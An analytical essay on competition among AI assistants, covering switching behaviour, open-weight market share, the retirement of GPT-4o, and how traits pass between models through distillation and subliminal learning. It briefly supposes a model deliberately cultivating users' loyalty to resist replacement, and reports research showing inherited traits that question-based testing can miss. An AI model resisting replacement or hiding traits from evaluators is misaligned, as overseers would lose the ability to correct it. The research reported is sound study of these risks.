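Organisations can be slow to change supplier. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of US government agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. The agencies tended to buy from their existing vendor again, even after the study allowed for other reasons that vendor might have suited them. But when an employer does switch, it moves its whole staff at once. Workplace sign-ins to Claude's website have roughly quadrupled since March, according to Similarweb data in Big Technology.

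### Whether AI agents will make moving easy

According to the churn argument, AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, will take over the work of switching. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes agents that transfer a seller's listings and calendars between platforms, and agents that search several platforms at once for a buyer. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* proposes that users collect their own data and have an agent use it to personalise services from any company. The paper acknowledges that downloading and processing the data may currently be too burdensome for most people, but predicts that engineers will solve this.

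The usual reply is that what an assistant remembers about its users will still make it hard for them to leave. An agent can copy only what the old vendor releases, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* stresses that the user cannot reconstruct the rest from her own memory. The agent also needs to know a great deal about her to be useful, so if a company runs it, she may find it as hard to leave as the assistant was. The paper's long-term proposal, keeping the data and the model on her own device, would avoid this, but for now people mostly send their data to vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

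Both sides assume that users want to switch and find it difficult. In the search experiment, hardly anyone switched even with step-by-step help. Agents would make little difference to such users unless the agents suggested switching.

### How many assistants people use

Zou's June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults is the fullest account of how people divide their use among assistants. The respondents had all used an assistant in the previous month. They came from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey-takers, and Zou weighted their answers by age and education to match the population of AI users. Zou works for Profound, which helps businesses track how they appear in AI answers, so her employer has a commercial interest in this market.

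ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of people, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Copilot for 4%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. The share was 51% among people who mainly used Claude and 38% among those who mainly used Gemini.

People who mainly use Claude also rated habit lower as a reason for their choice than any other group did, at 3.3 out of 5, and gave the highest score, 4.0, to how well the assistant suited them. These ratings may understate habit, since people don't always notice their own habits.

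Other counts of how many assistants people use seem to contradict each other.

| Source | People | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, in Big Technology | Users of AI chatbots | Chatbots in active use | Over 80% use one, another 10% use two |
| Zou | 1,999 US adults who use AI | Ever tried a second assistant | About 80% |
| Zou | The same people | Different main assistants for different tasks | About 43% |
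| *Beyond Benchmarks* | 170 people, mostly from technology communities | Assistants used in the past six months | 82% used two or more |

*Beyond Benchmarks* recruited its respondents largely through Reddit forums about AI and technology, and about 80% of them used an assistant daily. Its conclusion that switching costs are negligible may hold for them but not for people who have never considered an assistant other than ChatGPT.

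But enthusiasts can't account for the whole gap. In Zou's broader sample, 85.7% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini. These add up to 163%, so at least 63% of the sample must have used both. That is hard to reconcile with Apptopia's finding that over 80% actively use just one assistant.

The two most likely differ because they count different things. Apptopia mainly tracks mobile apps, so it would miss that someone who uses ChatGPT on her phone also uses Gemini on her laptop. A survey respondent can also report using Gemini after asking it one question, which Apptopia may not count as active use. The time period matters too, since someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini every two weeks uses one assistant on most days but two in most months. All these figures could be roughly right if most people rely on one assistant and occasionally use others.

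How much influence the main assistant loses to a second one depends on what people use the second one for. Among people who used AI for coding, 33% mainly used Claude, far above its 7% share overall. ChatGPT and Gemini were more popular for factual questions than for coding. If a programmer moved all her coding to Claude but still asked ChatGPT about politics and her health, ChatGPT would lose many hours of her time but little of its chance to affect her opinions.

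Some people use a second assistant to check the first, as four participants in *One Is Not Enough* did when they needed reliable information. This can correct the first assistant's errors only where the two assistants' answers differ.

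## New vendors, open-weight models and the turnover of earlier platforms

Easy switching does little harm to a leading vendor unless someone builds an assistant worth switching to. A new vendor needs a model good enough to attract users, computing power to run it, a way to distribute it, and users' trust. Competitive models have become much cheaper to obtain since 2023, but the other three are still hard to get, as two Chinese companies found.

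### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, it was about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It put the base model's training cost at $5.6 million, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 is about $79 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubted it. But later entrants can avoid most of that expense by starting from published weights.

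Running a model has become cheaper too. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that a model as good as GPT-4 costs $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier. Mozilla attributes most of the drop to open-weight releases.

DeepSeek paid almost nothing for its early distribution. News media around the world covered R1, and within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in the US App Store. But the attention didn't make it a leading assistant. Graphite's session counts, described earlier, imply that DeepSeek had only about 4% of worldwide use in the third quarter of 2026.

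In July 2026, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a widely used index of model capability. Moonshot charged half as much per output token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model, so running the full set of tests cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also less than half as fast. Even so, within days demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and overtook it.

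Vendors find it hardest to win the trust of customers who answer to regulators. A bank or hospital wants a supplier it can audit and sue, and downloading a model's weights doesn't provide one. Chinese vendors are also harder to trust because Chinese law obliges them to cooperate with state intelligence. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government imposed a similar restriction that July. A customer can avoid sending its data to China by running the open weights on its own computers, but it still gets whatever the training put into the model.

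Investors seem to have thought K3 threatened other newcomers more than the leaders. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares fell 35% in Zhipu AI and 17% in MiniMax, two Chinese developers that rely heavily on selling their models. Futures linked to OpenAI fell 5% and those linked to Anthropic fell 2%. Other news moved markets on the same days, so K3 may not explain all of the difference.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. A US government centre that tests AI puts Chinese models about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

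The gap also depends on the task and on which open model a vendor picks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on stages of cybersecurity work, including writing rules that detect attacks. On every measure, scored from 0 to 1, the best open model beat the best closed one or came within 0.04 of it. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, was among the open models with a perfect score on one stage. But the median closed model beat the median open one on four of the five measures. Carey cites Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of longer tasks, on which GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%.

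### Who controls a published model

A company that keeps its weights private still controls its model after release. It can change overnight how the model answers every user's questions about a referendum. It can also refuse to serve a customer. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding assistant Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls for a law forbidding such refusals.

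A vendor that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. If DeepSeek went out of business, the other hosts could keep offering its model.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also retrain it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records warnings that people can remove a model's safeguards and that its maker may be unable to repair flaws centrally. If a company discovers that its closed model gives slanted answers about vaccines, it can correct the model for every user. If the weights are public, the company can release a better version, but people who like the slant can keep the old one or train it to be more slanted.

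The churn argument is correct that open-weight models give users a way to leave the large vendors' products. But open weights also allow a model lineage to outlast the company that started it, so its influence may continue even though the company no longer controls it.

Few individuals will run a large model themselves, since that takes specialised chips and the expertise to use them. Control passes mainly to the companies that host open models or build products on them.

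### The brand and the model underneath

Lindy sells an AI assistant for office work and runs it on other companies' models. In 2026 it moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that the move saves millions of dollars. Lindy's customers therefore stopped using Anthropic's models through Lindy without having to switch assistants or even know about the change.

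A company can also present a retrained open model as its own. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor didn't confirm it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until users spotted references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest. A small amount of later training can change some habits completely and leave others unchanged, so the share of Composer 2's behaviour that comes from Kimi may not be a quarter. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since begun training models from scratch, so Composer may change lineage again.

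Apple's Siri is a more complicated case. Google (2026) and Apple announced in a joint statement in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would be the basis of Apple's next models, including those behind Siri. This seemed to mean that Siri would run on Gemini, but *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) reports that Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters in June that Apple uses none of the models Google supplies to its own customers.

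In MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain ‘none’ of Google’s Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, describes Apple training four of its models on proprietary data and refining them with outputs from Gemini, which is a form of distillation. Someone who switched from Gemini to Siri would therefore move to a product and models that belong to Apple, but those models would still derive partly from Gemini.

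### Price and use on OpenRouter

If people chose models on quality and price alone, cheap open models should have taken over quickly. Nagle and Yue tested this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software can send requests to models from many companies. Switching models there is much easier than usual because developers don't need to set up an account and connection with each company.

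Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed and about 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on a test of graduate-level science. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

The study gives two price comparisons, which later accounts sometimes confuse. Over the whole period, open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones, so closed models were about six times as expensive. In the summer of 2025, closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times as much as the $0.23 average for open models.

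After adjusting for price and measured performance, Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model was used 63% to 88% less than a comparable closed one. Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty, lack of information and distrust of foreign models as possible reasons, but their data can't separate these.

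The preference for closed models was much weaker a year later. The investor Tunguz found that open models accounted for 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in June 2026. At Vercel, whose gateway connects business software to models, open models rose from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June, according to the company's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). They reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

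| Period | Marketplace and source | Models counted | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue | All closed models | About 80% |
| One week in January 2026 | OpenRouter, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 62% |
| June 2026 | OpenRouter, Tunguz | All closed models | 30.9% |
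| One week in July 2026 | OpenRouter, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* | Closed models from the same four companies | 23% |
| June 2026 | Vercel, Vercel | All closed models | 71% |
| 22 August 2026 | Vercel, Constellation Research | All closed models | 38% |

Some of what looked like a preference in 2025 may have been delay. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that major open models gained use quickly after release and kept it. The largest shift came in spring 2026, after a run of cheap Chinese releases that included DeepSeek V4, and the trend has continued since. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models on the platform in the week to 22 November 2026 were Chinese, up from one a year earlier. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed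 65 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens.

The share held by closed models from the four American companies fell, but their use rose from 4.6 trillion tokens a week in January 2026 to 13.2 trillion in July. Use of ChatGPT's website also did not fall when its share did.

Customers also still spent most of their money on closed models. At Vercel in June, open models processed 29% of the tokens but received less than 4% of the spending, so their average price per token was at most about a tenth of that of closed models. Much of the work that moved to open models was therefore probably work that customers wouldn't pay much for.

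OpenRouter accounted for less than 1% of the market for models sold through programming interfaces in 2025, and its figures exclude vendors' own chat apps. In July 2026, only 6.1% of American businesses that buy AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

Token counts are also a poor measure of influence on people. A coding agent can use a million tokens while its owner reads one paragraph, whereas a person deciding how to vote might use a few hundred. The marketplace data support the claim that a new model can take work from the leaders within months when switching is easy and the price difference is large. They give little reason to expect that someone with a free ChatGPT account, who never sees token prices, would switch as readily.

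### Platforms that fell, and one that didn't

People who expect today's assistants to disappear often point to earlier internet companies. AltaVista was one of the most popular search engines of the late 1990s, but Google replaced it within a few years. News Corporation bought the social network MySpace for $580 million in 2005. Facebook overtook it in the United States in 2009, and News Corporation sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

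AltaVista's users could try Google by typing a different address, and they had no stored history that mattered to leave behind. AI assistants are like early search engines in that people can try a rival in a minute and the market is still growing fast, which helps newcomers. But assistants now store information about their users, which gives people something to lose by switching. Google's results were also plainly better than AltaVista's, while today's leading assistants are close enough in quality that many people would notice little improvement after switching.

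MySpace was protected by a network effect that AltaVista lacked, because people went where their friends were. This kept users on MySpace while it was growing but drew them away once their friends began to leave. Assistants lack this network effect, as Evans pointed out, so they have neither that protection nor that weakness. ChatGPT's users would mostly have to leave one at a time, for their own reasons.

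Google Search doesn't fit the churn argument well. Users could leave it as easily as they could leave AltaVista, and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on a rival, yet Google has handled about 90% of searches worldwide for most of the past two decades. The search experiment described earlier helps explain this, since many people never reconsidered their search engine and others underrated one they hadn't tried. Google also paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, and in 2024 a US judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly.

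Assistants resemble Google Search in several ways. Vendors can learn from how hundreds of millions of people use their products, and a new company can't buy that experience. Gemini also benefits from Google's control of Android and Chrome. ChatGPT, the current leader, depends much more on people choosing to open it. It has already lost a larger share of website visits in one year than Google Search lost in most decades, so it looks less secure than Google did at its most dominant.

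A few famous cases can't show how often leading platforms fall, especially since people remember the dramatic failures. After AltaVista and MySpace fell, their users kept searching and posting with other companies. The two failures therefore support both the claim in the churn argument that vendors can fall and the claim in the layer argument that the use moves elsewhere.

Search has a case similar to Lindy's. Between 2000 and 2004, people who searched on Yahoo got results from Google's engine. Yahoo then switched to its own engine but kept the same website and name.

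### How few companies make the models

New assistants can keep appearing while a few companies supply the models they run on. Ramzanali and Wheeler call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the dominant model builders. They report that in the summer of 2025, nine in ten companies in the startup programme Y Combinator were built around AI, and that nearly all of these depended on those three builders. Building a competing model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

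Chips limit the number further. Nvidia supplies most of the advanced chips for training and running models, and the United States restricts which ones Chinese companies can buy. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between early 2025 and early 2026, although some investors had expected R1's low training cost to reduce demand for chips. Cheaper models led people to use more AI, and newcomers have to compete with the largest companies for the chips to run it.

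The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot means "three" is now too low, at least for software developers. The order at the top also changes quickly. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which covers a year of OpenRouter data, shows xAI in first place from September to November 2025 and later outside the top five. DeepSeek fell to seventh in March 2026 but was first by June. Google, however, was in the top five every month, while Mistral had 0.6% of the year's tokens. Much of the turnover came from established model makers changing places.

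Open-weight models are also concentrated, because developers tend to build on the same few. Technically's *What's going on with open weight models* cites a finding that 70% of models derived from existing ones came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The share derived from Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to 10% between late 2023 and March 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among scientists, with Qwen making up half of the open-weight choices in research papers that used a single model family. Llama's decline shows that a leading open family can lose its place, but much of the share it lost went to a single successor.

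When assistants share models, some users who switch assistants stay on the same model. Suppose there are ten equally popular assistants, four built on one model, three on a second and three on a third. A user leaves one and picks another of the remaining nine at random. If she leaves one of the first four, she has a three in nine chance of getting the same model again; otherwise, she has a two in nine chance. On average, about 27% of moves change the assistant but not the model, compared with none if each assistant had its own model.

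Even those moves can change the answers a person gets, because each company can retrain a shared model or give it different instructions. Cursor itself did three quarters of the computing for Composer 2. A company that only puts its name on someone else's model changes much less.

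## What carries over when one model replaces another

Like Lindy's customers, users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can get a different model without changing assistants. This happens whenever the vendor retires a model, usually whether or not users wanted a new one. The old model's influence on them may end that day, unless the new model behaves the same way. The churn argument depends on new models inheriting little from the ones they replace.

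### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original one. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI gave users no warning period before it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, old conversations with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5. Many people protested, some under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again.

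Free users could not select GPT-4o, and even subscribers didn't always get the model they had selected. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation. This probably most affected the people who were most attached to GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's audience, that was at most about a million people. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters called the figure misleading. They said ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5 automatically and free users had no choice.

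OpenAI went ahead with removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 641 days after the model's release. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

Supporters of GPT-4o kept campaigning but asked for less over time. They first wanted the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its weights, and by July 2026 one group was asking the company at least not to delete them. A petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by October, while one asking for the weights had 472.

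### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed relational attachment, for example by describing GPT-4o as a friend or mourning its loss. About 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in the discussion, so the 27% is not an estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who were attached to the model.

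Other studies found quite different rates. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, but these posts made up only 15% of all those clear enough to classify. Part of the difference is probably because Wu's collection covered months of campaigning and included many posts that circulated petitions or criticised OpenAI.

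The way OpenAI removed the model also mattered. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" to describe the change also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. However, only 31 posts used such strong language.

Many protesters said that the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model scored the replies. Average empathy scores were too close to tell apart, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. But the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

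The protesters may still have noticed a real difference. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the ones subscribers moved to, and scores near the top of a scale leave little room to show differences. The scripted user also couldn't respond to anything the model said, so the test could hardly measure the rapport that people described. The test does show that a successor can keep one trait and lose another, so there may be no single answer to how much carries over.

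### Whether attachment can keep a model in use

GPT-4o returned for six months because its users demanded it, which required no planning by the model. Naito expects attachment to make some vendors keep old models longer than is technically sensible, and to make later safety changes harder. A model that deliberately cultivated its users' loyalty might be even harder to replace or change.

But OpenAI still retired GPT-4o, and by then few people were choosing it. Nearly everyone else had moved to GPT-5 because OpenAI made it the default, much as defaults moved people between search engines in the experiment described earlier. A small group's attachment to GPT-4o delayed the retirement but did not prevent it.

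The protesters showed little interest in moving to a rival. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few accounts of people leaving. One user, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another company's assistant would not replace Rui for someone who feels that way. But these studies probably undercount people who quietly moved to Claude or Gemini, since they had less reason to post under the hashtag.

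If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its supporters could have paid another company to host it.

Some of GPT-4o's manner may have survived in its successors. OpenAI says that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational a week before it announced GPT-4o's retirement, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Users had learned from GPT-4o what to expect from an assistant, and OpenAI then adjusted later models to meet those expectations. MacAskill and Davidson had predicted this kind of effect in an earlier essay.

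### How a successor comes to resemble its predecessor

An old model's influence carries over most directly when a developer builds the new model from the old one's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi. Related models can also stay in use in a product's other features. After OpenAI removed the text version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, voice conversations and image generation still used similar base models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

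A habit can also pass from one model to the next through reused training data. ChatGPT once had an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors about creatures when it trained this personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, so the other third appeared in responses where users had not chosen that personality.

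Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a rewarded habit can spread when a model's outputs become training data. GPT-5.5 also had the goblin habit, because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. OpenAI then withdrew the nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. It could do this because the goblins were easy to notice. A slight slant in answers about taxation could pass between models in the same way, but it would be harder to notice, and there would be no single word to filter out.

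Written specifications can make models alike even if they share no weights or data. If a company's guidelines require every model to give both sides of a political question, each new model will learn to do so. A retiring model might also contribute to such guidelines. 量子位 reports that Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them, asks for any thoughts they have about later models, and keeps the answers.

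People publish AI assistants' writing on the web, and all vendors later collect it as training data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that this can link models unintentionally.

Companies can also copy another vendor's model on purpose by training their own on its responses, which is called distillation. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo 2 partly on GPT-4o's responses. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models' outputs to train competitors, and both have reported attempts to collect outputs for that purpose.

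### Detecting which model a lineage came from

A company that distils a rival's model may not admit it, and later training might erase the evidence. Jang and colleagues developed a test that needs only the models' answers. They replace each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and count how often each sequence of three to five parts of speech occurs. These counts form a profile of sentence structure for each candidate teacher model. They drop the sequences that all the candidates use about equally, then check whether the suspected student's answers are unusually close to one candidate's profile, given how close the candidates are to each other.

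The test was tried on 12 published models descended from two small Qwen models that had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Various groups had since trained the descendants further, ten of them without any more of R1's answers. The test identified R1 as the source for all 12, using either mathematics or conversation prompts. It also correctly ruled out R1 for the two Qwen models as they were before training on R1's answers. An older method that also uses parts of speech identified R1 as the source for nine of the 12 with mathematics prompts and only one with conversation prompts.

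R1's sentence patterns therefore survived later training by other people, which is evidence against the idea that each round of training overwrites what came before. But a preference for certain sentence structures is very different from an opinion, and people who read these models' answers may not know where the structures came from. The test also works less well when the candidate teachers are closely related models, such as successive releases from one company.

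### Subliminal learning

The goblin habit could spread through text that mentioned goblins. A trait can also pass from one model to another through text with no apparent connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues.

1. The researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats.
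2. They gave it short lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and had it continue them.
3. They discarded any output in the wrong format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on those numbers.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal. It sometimes chose cats, and even made cat puns.

Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any prompt, including a list of numbers, then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, its own weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this points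 in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different J, and the result may be negative. The proof covers only small steps and doesn't show how strong the effect will be.

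### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through successive generations of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to prefer owls. This teacher model wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists. They kept only the continuations containing nothing but digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on them. That student wrote the numbers for the next student, and so on for ten generations.

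The researchers ran three such lineages. They asked each model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, asking each question three times, and counted the answers that mentioned owls.

| Model | Answers that mentioned owls |
|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% |
| First generation | 55.6% (100 of 180) |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% (38 of 180) |
| Original Qwen model | 0% (0 of 300) |

Most of the loss came in the first generation. From the first generation to the fifth, each mentioned owls on average 86% as often as the one before, and from the fifth to the tenth, 93% as often. If every generation had lost as large a share as the first, only about 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth. At a steady 93%, the rate would take almost ten more generations to halve, but the experiment was too short to show whether the preference would eventually disappear.

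Counting how often the students mentioned owls also missed part of what they had inherited. The researchers measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's toward that of the owl-loving teachers. In the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% as large as in the teachers. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that had been present throughout training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the internal shift remained. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers. A vendor that tested its new model only by asking it questions could therefore miss an inherited trait.

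These three lineages were not typical. The researchers chose two of the teachers because much of their output passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in random starting conditions, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. When the researchers tried a teacher that mostly wrote words instead of numbers, its students had little to train on and didn't acquire the preference. In two further trials with more adjustable weights, less than 2% of the first student's answers mentioned owls.

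Every student also started from the same Qwen model and trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. Vendors sometimes replace their base models and use data from many sources, which could dilute a trait. They may also keep training the same model instead of starting from a fresh copy, and nobody has tested how that would affect the owl preference.

### Transfer between different models

The churn argument is mostly about users who move to another company's model, which will usually have started training from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether preferences can pass between such models. They mainly used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Some versions had started from the same random weights, and some had seen the same training data in the same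 order.

Again, the students trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a favourite animal, while the controls trained on numbers from a model without one. Tang and colleagues then compared how likely each student and its matching control were to name the animal, and repeated this under many training settings.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
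|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initialization and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

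The medians cover only runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than any control was. Among runs with the same Pythia model, 97% met this condition, and their median gain was 35.3 points. Among runs in which both initialization and data order differed, only 19% met it, and their median gain was 0.8 points. The typical gain across all runs in this second group was probably even smaller, because the 0.8 figure leaves out the 81% that didn't meet the condition.

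The cross-model effect is still real. When both properties differed, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. A few gains were large, up to 61.1 points, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the students had become worse at ordinary language.

Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of those pairs, the student's preference for bears grew more than it did with a teacher built on the student's own base model. The training text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities included the word, and most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities.

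A company that distils its own model can use all of the model's output probabilities, but a competitor that copies answers through an app usually gets only the text. Hidden preferences are therefore more likely to pass to the company's own next model than to a competitor's, unless the company publishes its weights.

### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Many experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank training (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that can change its behaviour only in a limited number of directions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from this method. Vo and colleagues report that the effect vanished in that paper's experiments when training could change all the weights. Their own experiments used low-rank training, so their owl results are open to the same objection.

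Tang and colleagues got a preference to pass between copies of Pythia when training changed all the weights, so low-rank training isn't strictly necessary. But a result from one very small model doesn't show how common the effect is without low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

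A company building a major new model normally trains all its weights, while customers who adapt a finished model often use low-rank training. If the effect is mostly confined to low-rank training, hidden traits would spread mainly through these adapted versions.

The traits in these experiments are also much simpler than the ones that matter for influence. The researchers deliberately gave the teacher models strong preferences for animals, trees or colours. A vendor's model is more likely to have a weak, unplanned slant that depends on the question, and no one has shown that such a slant would survive ten generations.

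### How far traits could outlast market share

A model's hidden traits are most likely to survive in later models from the same vendor, especially if they share a base model. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under nine months. If each release in that period counted as a generation, ten generations would take about a year and a half at the same pace. A trait that declined like the owl preference would lose most of its strength in that time, even if the base model stayed the same.

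Traits that users notice and like could last much longer, because vendors have a reason to restore them whenever they fade. If people keep asking for a warm manner, OpenAI and its competitors can train it into every new model. GPT-4o's style could then remain common long after anyone last copied its weights or data.

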